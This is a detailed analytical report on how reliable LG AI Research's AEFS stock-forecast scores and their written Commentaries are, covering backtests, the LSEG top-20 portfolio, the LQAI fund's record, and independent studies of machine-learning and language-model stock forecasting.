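A Commentary can be useful even if it doesn't faithfully explain the score. It can point a reader to a filing or a risk worth investigating, especially at a small company that few analysts follow. Its errors can also be informative. If it describes a merger that Harlow cancelled last week as still pending, an analyst can see that the system may be using old news and treat the score with caution. But the information in a Commentary may not have affected the score, so neither an error nor the absence of errors proves whether the score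 is right.

Readers may also become less critical when they have an explanation. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with forecasts of a household's electricity use. They asted two AI models, standing in for human readers, to judge how large the error in each forecast was. The models were right 45.0 percent of the time without a written explanation, 47.9 percent with one, and 45.8 percent with an explanation of a different forecast. These differences were too small to be meaningful. The models' average confidence rose slightly with either explanation, from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one.

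The researchers then corrupted the data behind some forecasts. The AI judges identified 30 percent of those forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15 percent when they saw one. The explanations described the bad data as if they made sense. People might react differently, but the result is a reason to check a Commentary against its sources before relying on it.

### A test of faithfulness

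LG could test whether its Commentaries are faithful by changing the inputs they mention and checking whether the scores change. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same principle, changing one factor and then comparing whether the decision changed with whether the explanation mentions that factor.

For Harlow, LG would replace the 6 percent revenue surprise with revenue that only met expectations, edit the earnings release and news articles to match, leave everything else unchanged and run the whole system again. It would then restore the revenue figure, remove the rise in the share price, which the Commentary didn't mention, and run the system a second time. If the score fell from 85 to 83 in the first run and from 85 to 59 in the second, that would show that the Commentary had left out the main reason for the score.

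LG would need to repeat this test on several hundred stocks, chosen at random and including small companies, because one stock would prove little. It would also have to run the system several times with nothing changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a change in the score should count only if it is larger than this normal variation. Where two inputs overlap, such as an earnings release and an article about it, LG would have to change both, because the system could otherwise get the same information from the unchanged one.

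If the inputs that the Commentaries mention moved the scores much more than the inputs they leave out, customers would have good evidence that the explanations are faithful. Customers can't test this themselves because they receive only the finished scores and texts. LG could test it on stored data and publish the average change in score for each group of inputs, without revealing how its models work.

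## How accurate were the scores in the companies' own tests?

In LG's tests, stocks with very high scores rose over the next four weeks 57 percent of the time, and stocks with very low scores fell 59 percent of the time. Portfolios of high-scoring stocks also beat the US market. These are good results for four-week stock forecasts, but nearly all of them come from before the product went on sale, and trading costs could eliminate much of the portfolios' advantage.

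| Test | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research: stocks scoring 81 to 100 | January 2021 to December 2024 | Average 20-day return of +3.1 percent, 57 percent hit rate |
| LG AI Research: stocks scoring 1 to 20 | January 2021 to December 2024 | Average 20-day return of −4.0 percent, 59 percent hit rate |
| LG AI Research: a portfolio based on the scores | 2020 to 2024 | More than 35 percentage points ahead of the S&P 500 in total |
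| LSEG: the 20 top-scoring stocks, chosen again each month | 2025 | 36.92 percent, against 16.36 percent for SPY |

### Hit rates and average returns

In its first test, LG AI Research grouped the scores into ranges and measured how each stock's price moved over the next 20 trading days. It compared the hit rates with a coin toss and called them evidence of "true predictive skill rather than chance."

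Stocks don't rise exactly half the time, so a coin toss isn't quite the right comparison. If 55 percent of four-week returns in the period were gains, someone with no skill would be right about 55 percent of the time when forecasting a rise and 45 percent of the time when forecasting a fall. Without skill, the two hit rates should add up to about 100, but LG's add up to 116. About 57 percent of the high-scoring stocks rose, compared with about 41 percent of the low-scoring ones, and a generally rising or falling market can't easily explain a gap that wide.

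The S&P 500 rose by about 57 percent over those four years before dividends, or roughly 0.9 percent every 20 trading days. On average, the high-scoring stocks beat that by about 2.2 percentage points and the low-scoring stocks trailed it by about 4.9. By this measure, the scores were better at finding losers than winners. The average return of all 5,000 or so stocks would be a fairer comparison than the S&P 500, but LG's article doesn't discuss it.

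Fund managers can use a low score to avoid a stock they might otherwise buy. To profit directly from a low score, they would have to sell the stock short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Shares in very small companies are often expensive or impossible to borrow.

An average can also depend on a handful of stocks. If 100 high-scoring stocks returned 3.1 percent on average and one of them tripled in price, the other 99 averaged only 1.1 percent. Such jumps are much more common among tiny companies than large ones, so the median return, which half of the stocks beat, would also be useful.

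The test results also depend on the starting price. Customers receive the scores about five hours before the market opens, so the opening price is the first one at which most of them can trade. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 on Monday and it then reports excellent results. The system processes them overnight and gives the stock a 90. On Tuesday the shares open at $108, and four weeks later they cost $106. A test that starts from Monday's close would count the forecast as right, with a return of 6 percent, but a customer who bought at Tuesday's open lost 1.9 percent. LG doesn't explain which price its test starts from. If it uses the previous close, the results could include gains that no customer could have made.

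### Could the hit rates be luck?

A system that scored 5,000 stocks every trading day for four years would produce about 5 million scores. These forecasts are far from independent, so a hit rate of 57 percent does not rule out luck the way it would with 5 million independent forecasts.

Each forecast covers 20 trading days, so daily forecasts for the same stock overlap. The roughly 1,005 trading days in four years contain only about 50 separate 20-day periods. Also, when the whole market jumps, most of the high-scoring stocks rise at once, so hundreds of correct forecasts may reflect a single event.

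The standard error shows how far a hit rate typically strays from its true value through luck. For a forecaster with no skill and a true hit rate of 50 percent, it is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of independent forecasts)

| Independent forecasts | Standard error | Distance of 57 percent from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 1.0 standard errors |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 2.2 standard errors |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.1 standard errors |
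| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.4 standard errors |

Researchers usually want a result to be at least two standard errors from what luck would produce. If the 50 separate periods were the only independent observations, 57 percent would fall short of that, and a forecaster with no skill would score at least 57 percent about one time in six. With 1,000 independent observations, 57 percent would be very strong evidence of skill.

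Fifty is too pessimistic, since it assumes that all the high-scoring stocks rise or fall together in each period. A standard formula gives a more realistic number. Suppose 500 stocks score above 80 on a given day and the correlation between any two of their outcomes is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They are worth this many independent forecasts:

500 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.1) = 9.8

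Over 50 periods, that is equivalent to about 490 independent forecasts, and 57 percent would be roughly three standard errors from 50. If the correlation were 0.3, the total would be about 166, and 57 percent would be 1.8 standard errors away. The 500 stocks and the correlations are invented for this example, but LG could calculate the real figures.

The results for the low-scoring stocks make luck less likely. A lucky run in the market would have made the forecasts for one group look better and those for the other look worse, but the forecasts did well for both. The most convincing evidence would be the gap between the two groups in each of the 50 periods. If the high-scoring stocks did better in 40 of them, that would be hard to explain by luck. The evidence would be much weaker if the gap came mostly from a few months in 2021.

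None of these calculations can show a flaw in the backtest itself. If the method had access to information from after the forecast date, its hit rate would be too high no matter how many forecasts it made.

### Palantir and Kezar

LG AI Research uses two stocks as examples, Palantir with a score of 92 and Kezar with a score of 12, and both moved in the forecast direction. LG's article doesn't include the dates of the scores or how far the prices moved.

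If the hit rates in LG's test are right, the chance that one high score and one low score both turn out correct is about one in three (0.57 × 0.59 = 0.34), compared with one in four for two coin tosses. LG had thousands of scores a day to choose from, so it could have found hundreds of equally good pairs even if the system had no skill.

The two stocks were also fairly easy cases. Palantir's share price more than quadrupled in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025, while Kezar had lost most of its value since 2021. If the scores date from those two years, an investor who expected each stock to keep moving in the same direction would probably have made the same forecasts. A more informative example would be a stock that had been falling for months, received a high score and then recovered.

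### Are the scores a known factor in disguise?

LG tested whether the scores just repeat well-known factors such as momentum and volatility, which is how much a stock's price swings. It used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same stocks. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they don't tend to rise or fall together, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. LG reports that the scores are "largely independent" of the factors, and argues that investors can therefore combine them with the factor models they already use.

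If the correlations are low across the market, AEFS is not a simple momentum ranking, which is useful to know. But a portfolio of top-scoring stocks can still depend heavily on a factor, as these five invented stocks show:

| Stock | Score | Typical yearly price swing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 percent |
| B | 70 | 25 percent |
| C | 50 | 15 percent |
| D | 30 | 25 percent |
| E | 5 | 60 percent |

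The Spearman correlation between the score and the price swing is exactly zero because the two most volatile stocks have the highest and lowest scores. An investor who buys only the top-scoring stock still gets one of those two. AEFS could plausibly show this pattern, because a system that forecasts large moves is likely to give its most extreme scores to stocks that move a lot.

A correlation across 5,000 stocks therefore shows little about the 20 in LSEG's portfolio. A better test would compare that portfolio's monthly returns with those of portfolios built on momentum, volatility, company size and other factors. Any return the factors didn't account for would be the scores' contribution.

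Low correlation alone doesn't show that the scores are good either, since random numbers would also have low correlation. LG accepts this and bases its argument on low correlation together with accuracy. It also says that adding AEFS to multi-factor models makes them more robust, but its discussion of this "synergy effect" contains no figures.

### The portfolio from 2020 to 2024

LG also built a portfolio from the scores and compared it with the S&P 500. Over five years the portfolio finished more than 35 percentage points ahead, and LG describes the outperformance as consistent. This test starts a year earlier than the hit-rate test, so it includes the crash and recovery at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. LG doesn't explain why the two tests start at different times.

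LG's portfolio beat the S&P 500 by a total of 35 percentage points over five years. The index rose by about 82 percent in that time, before dividends. If LG's comparison also leaves out dividends, its portfolio gained about 117 percent. That is 16.8 percent a year, about four points more than the index's 12.7 percent. Most professional fund managers would be very pleased with that result, but it is much smaller than LG's other test might suggest. In that test, stocks scoring above 80 gained an average of 3.1 percent over 20 trading days. An investor who earned that much every 20 trading days would make about 47 percent a year.

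The difference could have several causes. LG may have limited the portfolio to large companies, whose prices are harder to forecast because so many analysts study them. It may also have included stocks with lower scores, or kept stocks for longer than four weeks. The high scores may have been concentrated in a few good months, which would raise the average return per forecast more than the return of a portfolio that was invested all the time. LG's account doesn't cover how it chose the stocks, how often it traded or whether it subtracted costs. Customers shouldn't expect to earn 3.1 percent a month by buying stocks with high scores.

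If LG replaced the whole portfolio every month and did not count trading costs, an average cost of about 0.3 percent per replacement would have cancelled the advantage over five years.

LG says the portfolio also improved on the S&P 500 in three measures that allow for risk. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, such as short-term government debt, divided by the portfolio's volatility. The information ratio is the return above the index's, divided by how much that difference varies. Drawdown is the fall from a portfolio's highest value to a later low. It is odd to say that the information ratio improved relative to the S&P 500, because an index has no excess return over itself. An improvement in the other two would suggest that the portfolio didn't beat the market just by taking more risk.

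### The top-20 portfolio in 2025

LSEG's test is the easiest to follow because LSEG gives its main rules. The portfolio held 20 stocks in equal amounts, chosen again each month. At the end of 2025, it was 20.56 points ahead of SPY.

The result excludes fees, trading costs and slippage, the gap between the expected and actual price of a trade. Suppose all 20 stocks change every month, and selling the old ones and buying the new ones costs a fixed percentage of the portfolio's value. That percentage would cancel the whole advantage over SPY if:

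1.3692 × (1 − cost)¹² = 1.1636

The answer is about 1.35 percent per month. Smaller costs would still reduce the return considerably:

| Cost of each monthly replacement | Return for 2025 | Difference from SPY |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9 percent | +20.6 points |
| 0.1 percent | 35.3 percent | +18.9 points |
| 0.5 percent | 28.9 percent | +12.6 points |
| 1 percent | 21.4 percent | +5.0 points |
| 1.35 percent | 16.3 percent | About 0 |
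| 2 percent | 7.4 percent | −8.9 points |

If only half of the stocks changed each month, the cost of replacing a stock could be about twice as high before the advantage disappeared. LSEG doesn't say how many changed.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the companies. Shares in a giant such as Microsoft are so heavily traded that replacing them costs a small fraction of 1 percent. For a nano-cap, buyers might be offering $0.98 a share while sellers want $1.02. Selling one such stock and buying another would cost about 4 percent, three times the break-even figure. A large order would also push the price up. A fund with $10 million would have to put $500,000 into each of the 20 stocks, which could exceed several days' trading in a nano-cap.

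LSEG doesn't state which stocks were eligible. If the 20 stocks came from all 5,000 or so, many could have been very small, because small companies greatly outnumber large ones. If they came from the S&P 500, most of the advantage would remain after trading costs. The list of eligible stocks is probably the most useful detail LSEG could add to its fact sheet.

Dividends are a smaller problem. The S&P 500 gained about 16.4 percent in 2025 without dividends and about 17.9 percent with them, so LSEG's figure for SPY almost certainly leaves them out. The comparison is reasonably fair if the figure for the top-20 portfolio also leaves them out. If it includes them, the true advantage is about 19 percentage points instead of 20.56, and the break-even cost falls to about 1.25 percent.

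### Is SPY a fair comparison?

SPY holds about 500 large companies and gives the biggest ones the most weight. An equally weighted portfolio of 20 stocks, possibly small ones, is a very different investment, and its return depends much more on luck. One stock that doubled in a month would add five percentage points to that month's return, so four such stocks over the year could account for nearly all of the advantage.

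A rough calculation shows how large the effect of luck could be. Suppose that news about each company typically moves its share price by 15 percent a month, which is plausible for small companies. For 20 stocks over 12 months, the typical effect on the portfolio would be:

15 ÷ √20 × √12 = 11.6 percentage points

LSEG's advantage of 20.56 points is about 1.8 times the typical effect of luck. This is encouraging but not conclusive. For large companies, with typical moves of 8 percent, the typical effect of luck would be 6.2 points, so the result would be much harder to explain by luck.

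LSEG calls the result "strong alpha generation." Alpha is the part of a return that the investor's exposure to the market, and often to known factors, doesn't explain. The whole 20.56 points would count as alpha only if the portfolio carried the same risks as SPY. Suppose it tended to move 1.5 times as much as the market and a safe investment returned 4 percent. Without any skill in choosing stocks, its expected return for the year would be:

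4 + 1.5 × (16.36 − 4) = 22.5 percent

Just over six points of the advantage would then come from taking more risk, and the portfolio would be expected to lose more than SPY in a bad year.

Small company size alone doesn't explain the result, because the Russell 2000, an index of about 2,000 smaller US companies, rose only about 11 percent in 2025 before dividends. The portfolio would look even better against that index.

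The fairest comparison would be with random portfolios. LSEG could draw 20 stocks at random each month from the same eligible list, calculate the return for the year and repeat this 10,000 times. If the AEFS portfolio beat 9,900 of them, the scores would explain much of its success. Beating only 8,000 would be weaker evidence, because a fifth of the random portfolios would have done as well or better.

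The result also depends on the rules LSEG chose for its portfolio. It could have held 10, 20, 50 or 100 stocks, replaced them weekly or monthly, and weighted them equally or by company size, which makes 16 possible portfolios. If LSEG tried several and published the best, the result would overstate how well the scores work, a problem known as data snooping. LSEG doesn't say whether it chose the rules before or after the year ended.

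Li, Kim and colleagues argue in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that data snooping and survivorship bias have made many investment strategies based on language models look better than they are. They blame tests that cover short periods and few stocks. Survivorship bias occurs when a test leaves out companies that have since gone bankrupt or left the stock market. AEFS covers far more stocks than most such strategies, but LG's backtests could still have survivorship bias if LG started with a recent list of companies. Leaving out failed companies would improve the returns of the high-scoring stocks, but it would also exclude some of the system's best forecasts, the low scores it gave to companies that later failed.

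### Results from before and after the launch

The tests for 2020 to 2024 cover years before the launch in September 2025. In the 2025 test, only the October, November and December portfolios came entirely after the launch. They account for three of the 12 selections, or 60 of the 240 places in the portfolio.

LG may have been producing and storing daily scores for some time before the launch, but neither company has said when daily scoring began. Scores stored at the time would be real forecasts, as reliable as those produced after the launch, if nobody changed them later. Any scores that LG calculated after the forecast date are at risk of look-ahead bias, partly because a language model may have learned from its training text what happened to a company after that date.

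By December 2026 the service had been on sale for more than 14 months, but neither company appears to have published a separate result for that period. No one outside the two companies appears to have published a test either. Jo's report on the Kiwoom agreement in April 2026 contains no accuracy figures, and neither does LG AI Research's July announcement of the Korean service. In September, *LG, 제조·금융·과학에 '엑사원' 투입…전문가 AI 사업화 속도* (김, 2026) reported that EXAONE BI uses an average of about 20,000 news items, financial data and company filings to analyse one company. That figure measures the amount of input, and more input doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

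LSEG already reports regularly on StarMine, its older family of models for ranking stocks. *StarMine Monthly Performance Report* (Dhillon, 2026) gives results by region and country for March 2026, when share prices fell in every region it covers. It uses decile spreads, which are the return of the top-scoring tenth of stocks minus the return of the bottom-scoring tenth. If the top tenth lost 2 percent in a month and the bottom tenth lost 6 percent, the spread would be +4 percentage points, even though an investor in the top tenth would have lost money.

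A monthly decile spread for AEFS would avoid several of the problems with the 2025 portfolio. With 5,000 stocks, each group would contain 500, compared with 20 in the portfolio, so a few lucky picks would matter much less. A general rise in the market would lift both the top and bottom groups and mostly cancel out. LSEG would still have to subtract the costs of trading and borrowing shares to show what an investor could have earned.

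Customers could also run this test themselves if they have kept the daily files, because a stored file shows the score as it was before the outcome was known. They would need to wait for more data, though, because the 14 months since the launch contain only about 15 separate four-week periods. If each period were worth 9.8 independent forecasts, as in the earlier example, the standard error would be about four percentage points, and even a live hit rate of 57 percent would be less than two standard errors from a coin toss.

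## How has the fund built on LG's stock forecasts performed?

LQAI, the exchange-traded fund that uses LG's forecasts to pick large US stocks, has done about as well as the US market. From its launch in November 2023 to the end of 2025, it gained 58.6 percent, compared with about 60 percent for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. LQAI moved well ahead in the first half of 2026, but by late November it had probably lost most of that lead.

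A traded fund is better evidence than a backtest because nobody can go back and change the results. LQAI bought its stocks at real prices before anyone knew how they would perform. Its returns are net of fees and trading costs, and an outside accounting firm audits its accounts.

### What LQAI holds

LG AI Research launched the fund, the LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF, with Qraft Technologies, a Korean company that builds AI investment systems. The fund holds stock in about 100 large companies. Every four weeks, the system chooses the stocks again and resets how much of each the fund owns.

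These changes can be large. ETF Central's *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF* lists the memory chip maker Micron as the biggest holding at the end of August 2026, at 6.9 percent of the fund. Two months later, Micron made up 4.2 percent. Weiss Ratings' page on the fund gives a yearly turnover of 567 percent, so LQAI replaced the equivalent of its whole portfolio more than five times in a year, or an average of over 40 percent of it at each four-week update.

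The system also writes a holdings report that explains each update. ETF Database (2024) argued that these reports keep the fund from being a "black box", but as with the Commentary, it is unclear whether the text gives the real reasons for the choices. LG AI Research says the process needs no human intervention. The data company FactSet adds, in ETF Database's *LQAI insight report*, that the fund's adviser still oversees it.

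LQAI charges 0.75 percent a year, or $75 on an investment of $10,000. SPY charges less than $10.

The fund is tiny. It had $7.3 million in October 2025, according to TradingView, but only $2.0 million by January 2026, after investors had withdrawn $4.65 million in a year. Stock Analysis' *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF (LQAI)* puts it at $2.2 million on 17 November 2026. At that size the fee brings in about $17,000 a year, so closure is a real possibility. The fund still trades, but investors had traded only four shares half an hour after the market opened on 17 November.

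### How far its record applies to AEFS

LG AI Research makes the forecasts behind both LQAI and AEFS, but LQAI chooses only among large companies, so it tests only part of what AEFS offers. If large companies' stock prices are harder to forecast, LQAI's record could understate how well the scores work for small stocks. It could also overstate the scores' practical value for small stocks, which cost much more to trade.

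The fund only buys stocks, so a forecast of a fall can help it only by keeping a stock out of the portfolio. In LG's own tests, low scores were more accurate than high ones. LG also runs its forecasts through portfolio optimisation, a separate step that sets how much of each stock to hold, so a good forecast can have little effect on the fund if the stock gets a small weight.

The models may differ too. LG describes LQAI as a fund built on price forecasts, whereas FactSet describes a system that balances five factors: profitability, size, value, momentum and volatility. FactSet's description closely resembles that of an older Qraft fund, so it may not cover LG's part of the work. LG was using its EXAONE Forecast model in EXAONE BI by September 2026, but hasn't said whether LQAI uses that model.

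### Returns since launch

The LQAI figures below come from PortfoliosLab's *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF (LQAI)*. PortfoliosLab's *LQAI vs. SPTM* compares LQAI with SPTM, a fund that tracks 1,500 US companies. All figures include dividends, and those for SPY are approximate.

| Period | LQAI | SPTM | SPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November to 31 December 2023 | +9.1 percent | +9.8 percent | About +9 percent |
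| 2024 | +27.8 percent | +23.9 percent | About +24.9 percent |
| 2025 | +13.7 percent | +16.9 percent | About +17.7 percent |
| Launch to the end of 2025 | +58.6 percent | +59.0 percent | About +60 percent |

LQAI beat SPY by about three percentage points in 2024 and trailed it by about four in 2025. Its fee cost investors roughly 1.6 percent over the whole period. Without the fee, its stocks would have done about as well as SPY.

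By 27 November 2026, LQAI was up 9.8 percent for the year, according to Trackinsight's *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF*. That puts its gain since launch at about 74 percent. SPY needed to gain about 8.4 percent in 2026 to match that total. Alpha Architect, a US fund company, reported that its own US stock fund was up 6.4 percent for the year on 30 November. That fund had trailed SPY by about two points in the first half. If the gap stayed the same, SPY was up about 8 or 9 percent, and LQAI and SPY were almost level after three years.

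PortfoliosLab calculates that LQAI had an alpha of 1.36 percent a year up to March 2026, but it includes dividends in LQAI's returns and not in those of the S&P 500, which it uses for comparison. Dividends add about 1.4 percentage points a year to the index's return, enough to account for the whole alpha without any skill.

LG's backtested portfolio had smaller falls than the S&P 500, but LQAI lost more than the index in the one big market fall since the fund launched. Between 19 February and 8 April 2025, LQAI lost 21.2 percent, compared with about 19 percent for the index.

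Three years is also too short to settle whether the forecasts work. Movements in the S&P 500 explain about 90 percent of the variation in LQAI's returns, and ETF Central gives the fund's volatility over one year as 18.9 percent. The typical yearly effect of everything other than the market is therefore:

√0.10 × 18.9 = 6.0 percentage points

Averaged over three years, that becomes:

6.0 ÷ √3 = 3.5 percentage points a year

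LG's portfolio for 2020 to 2024 beat the S&P 500 by about four percentage points a year. LQAI's record shows no sign of such an advantage, but it doesn't rule one out. Even if the forecasts were that good, ordinary bad luck could leave a fund like LQAI level with SPY after three years.

### The lead from August to August

LG AI Research writes that LQAI beat SPY by 6 percentage points "from August of last year to August of this year". The article is undated, but LG almost certainly means August 2024 to August 2025. The period can't have started in August 2023, because the fund didn't exist then, and the article describes the partnership with LSEG as new and includes a holdings report from September 2024.

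The claim is close to the fund's recorded returns. PortfoliosLab's monthly returns for LQAI compound to a gain of 20.5 percent from the end of August 2024 to the end of August 2025. The S&P 500 gained 15.9 percent with dividends and 14.4 percent without them, so LQAI led by 4.6 or 6.1 percentage points. The claim may differ slightly because LG left out SPY's dividends or used different start and end dates in August.

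Nearly all of that lead came from the last four months of 2024, when LQAI gained 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 gained about 4.6 percent. The fund was slightly behind in the first eight months of 2025. Over the whole of calendar year 2025, LQAI trailed SPY by four percentage points, even though eight of those months also fall in the earlier 12-month period.

| Period | LQAI | S&P 500 or SPY | Difference |
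|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to 30 April 2024 | +15.2 percent | +16.2 percent | −1.0 points |
| End of August 2024 to end of August 2025 | +20.5 percent | +15.9 percent | +4.6 points |
| Calendar year 2025 | +13.7 percent | About +17.7 percent | About −4 points |
| Year to 31 March 2026 | +19.4 percent | +17.8 percent | +1.6 points |
| 1 January to early June 2026 | +22.4 percent | About +11 percent | About +11 points |

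The first row comes from the *Annual Report* (2024) that Exchange Listed Funds Trust, the fund's legal owner, filed with the US market regulator. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) published the index return for the year to March 2026. The June figure for LQAI is from *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF* on MutualFunds.com.

The start date affects LQAI's reported return even without a comparison to a benchmark. On 26 October 2026, LQAI was up 17.2 percent since the start of the year but only 11.5 percent over 12 months, because it had lost money in the last two months of 2025. A month later, the gain for the year had fallen to 9.8 percent.

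### The claim about the first half of 2026

In September 2026, LG AI Research held an event in Seoul to present its specialised AI systems. Seoul Shinmun's *LG “전문가 AI가 고른 종목, S&P500보다 수익률 20% 앞서”* (2026) reported that LG's "AI ETF" had returned about 20 percent more than an ETF tracking the S&P 500 in the first half of the year. The newspaper's summary doesn't name the fund. LQAI is the most likely candidate because it is an ETF built on LG's forecasts and LG has compared it with SPY before.

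LQAI's share price implies a smaller lead than that, about 8 percentage points. The shares rose 18.3 percent before dividends, from $39.07 at the start of the year, according to MarketBeat, to $46.22 on 3 July, according to Pensions & Investments. SPY was up 10.8 percent as of early July, according to ETF Database.

"20 percent more" could have two meanings, and neither fits:

- **Percentage points:** LQAI would have needed a return of about 31 percent.
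- **A ratio:** a gain 20 percent larger than SPY's would have been only 12.9 percent. LQAI's gain was about 70 percent larger.

LQAI's own return is the closest match to 20 percent. LG or the newspaper may have presented the fund's whole gain as its lead over the index, or LG may have meant a different portfolio. Until LG publishes the calculation, 8 points is the better figure for LQAI's lead.

Even that lead may owe a lot to chip stocks, which were rising very quickly. ETF Database reported that in mid-2026 the fund's three largest holdings were the chip makers Micron and Nvidia and the memory company Sandisk. *AIQ Turned $10,000 Into $13,400 in Six Months as AI Chips Soared* (Smith, 2026) reported that AIQ, a fund of AI and technology companies, had gained 34 percent by early June. LG's forecasts may deserve credit for picking Micron, but an investor who bought an AI-themed fund like AIQ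 would have earned more.

### The M6 competition

LG AI Research also cites a "top placement" in the M6 forecasting competition of 2022, but doesn't give its rank or category. M6 was a live contest, so like LQAI it avoided the main weakness of a backtest. It ran for 12 rounds and ended in early 2023. Each round lasted four weeks, the same period that an AEFS score covers.

The teams worked with 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 ETFs. In each round they estimated the probability that each investment's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. They also chose a portfolio, which the organisers judged by its return relative to its risk. The organisers ranked the teams on their forecasts, on their portfolios, and on the two combined.

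A team with no information could give each fifth a probability of 20 percent. This scored 0.16 on the contest's measure of error, where lower is better. Most teams did worse, so a high placing was an achievement.

The M6 result is weaker evidence about AEFS, which forecasts whether a price will rise or fall. A team in M6 could correctly put a stock in the top fifth even if its price fell, as long as most of the others fell further. Luck could also have had a large effect over twelve rounds, and LG's models have changed since 2022.

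### Other funds run by AI

QRFT, a Qraft fund older than LQAI, began trading in May 2019 and used Qraft's own AI system to pick large US stocks. By April 2024 it had returned 15.2 percent a year, compared with 14.1 percent for the S&P 500, according to Exchange Listed Funds Trust. Qraft's momentum fund, AMOM, was also slightly ahead of the index, at 14.8 percent a year.

QRFT's advantage did not last. In mid-2026, ETF Database's *QRAFT AI Enhanced U.S. Large Cap ETF* put QRFT's return over the previous five years at 10.8 percent a year. PortfoliosLab's *SPY vs. QAI* put SPY's at 13.2 percent a year over about the same period. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $16,700 in QRFT and $18,600 in SPY. QRFT also trailed SPY over three years, by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

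AIEQ, which launched in 2017 as one of the first AI-run stock funds, gained 14.0 percent in 2025, according to PortfoliosLab's *AIEQ vs. SPRX*. That was almost the same as LQAI's return and nearly four percentage points less than SPY's.

QRFT last traded on 21 July 2026, and Stock Analysis' *QRAFT AI-Enhanced U.S. Large Cap ETF (QRFT)* now lists it as inactive. Two other Qraft funds had already closed after the funds' adviser, Exchange Traded Concepts (2024), announced the closures in February 2024. Funds often close because they attract too little money, so a closure doesn't prove that the stock picks were bad. But judging AI-run funds only by those still trading leaves out QRFT and its five years of trailing SPY.

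## What does independent research say about AI stock forecasts?

Independent researchers have found that AI can predict stock returns slightly better than chance, but trading costs can use up much of the benefit. They have also tested systems similar to AEFS and found several reasons why forecasts can perform better on past data than in actual use.

### Why returns are hard to predict

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, share prices already reflect the information that investors have. If news convinces investors that a $100 share will be worth $110 in four weeks, they buy at once and push the price close to $110. Someone who reads the same news an hour later may gain nothing by acting on it, even if they understand it perfectly.

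A share price's moves over the next month therefore depend mostly on news that nobody has yet. The hypothesis is less convincing in its strictest form, because investors need time to read what thousands of companies publish, and they would have no reason to read it if doing so never made them money.

A signal that works also tends to weaken as people use it. If shares of companies with fast-growing sales reliably gained 2 percent in the month after the sales figures came out, investors who noticed would buy right away. Their buying might push the price up 1.5 percent that day, leaving about 0.5 percent for the rest of the month.

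### What machine learning can find

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2018), Gu, Kelly and Xiu tested how much computers could predict despite this competition. Their data covered nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. The models had 920 inputs, built from 94 characteristics of each stock, eight economic indicators and the stock's industry. They judged the forecasts only on 1987 to 2016 and trained each year's model only on earlier years. They also assumed that investors had to wait at least four months for quarterly accounts, so that no model could use figures before they were public.

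They measured accuracy with out-of-sample R², which compares the forecasts with a forecast of zero for every stock. "Out-of-sample" means that the models had not learned from the data used in the test. The formula is:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared returns)

For example, suppose one stock gains 10 percent, another loses 8 percent, and a model forecast +1 and −1. Its errors are 9 and 7 points:

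1 − (81 + 49) ÷ (100 + 64) = 0.21, or 21 percent

Perfect forecasts would score 100 percent, and forecasts worse than zero for every stock would score below 0. Real results are much closer to 0 than in this example:

| Method | Monthly R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression with all 920 inputs | −3.46 percent |
| Ordinary regression with three inputs | 0.16 percent |
| Best neural network | 0.40 percent |

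With 920 inputs, ordinary regression picked up coincidental patterns, and its forecasts were worse than having no forecast. The neural networks handled the same inputs better, but 0.40 percent is still tiny. For a stock that typically moves 15 percent a month, it corresponds to forecasts of about one percentage point up or down (√0.004 × 15 = 0.95).

Such forecasts could still be profitable on paper. Each month, the researchers bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, putting more money into larger companies. With the best network's forecasts, this strategy earned an average of 2.3 percent a month before trading costs. Its annual Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 1.35, compared with 0.51 for holding the S&P 500.

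The most useful inputs were price trends, including momentum, followed by measures of how easily a stock trades and how much its price swings. Investors have known about many of these patterns for decades, so a fund that already uses them would gain less from the forecasts. The models did not use news or filings, so language models that do might improve the forecasts.

### Language models that research stocks

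The independent test most like AEFS is in Chen and Pu's *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026). Each trading day from April 2025, they asked a leading American AI model to research every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies. The model searched the web overnight, chose what to read and gave each stock a score from −5 to +5. They collected the scores before anyone knew the outcome, so this was not a backtest.

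By January 2026, a portfolio of the 20 top-scoring stocks, updated daily, had gained about 50 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the index. The test measured returns from the market's opening price, which an investor with the overnight scores could have paid, but did not deduct trading costs. After allowing for six known factors, the paper reports an alpha of 0.184 percent a day in its text and 0.334 percent in its tables. Both are large, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact size.

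The model's skill was limited to the stocks it ranked highest. By around the hundredth place in the ranking, the advantage had almost disappeared, and the lowest-scoring stocks did no worse than their exposure to known factors would predict. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is usually clear, while companies obscure bad news and social media adds noise to it. LG reports the opposite pattern for AEFS, with low scores slightly more accurate than high ones. LG's system covers many smaller companies and uses specialised forecasting models, so it may be better at identifying poor performers, but the live test provides no independent support for that.

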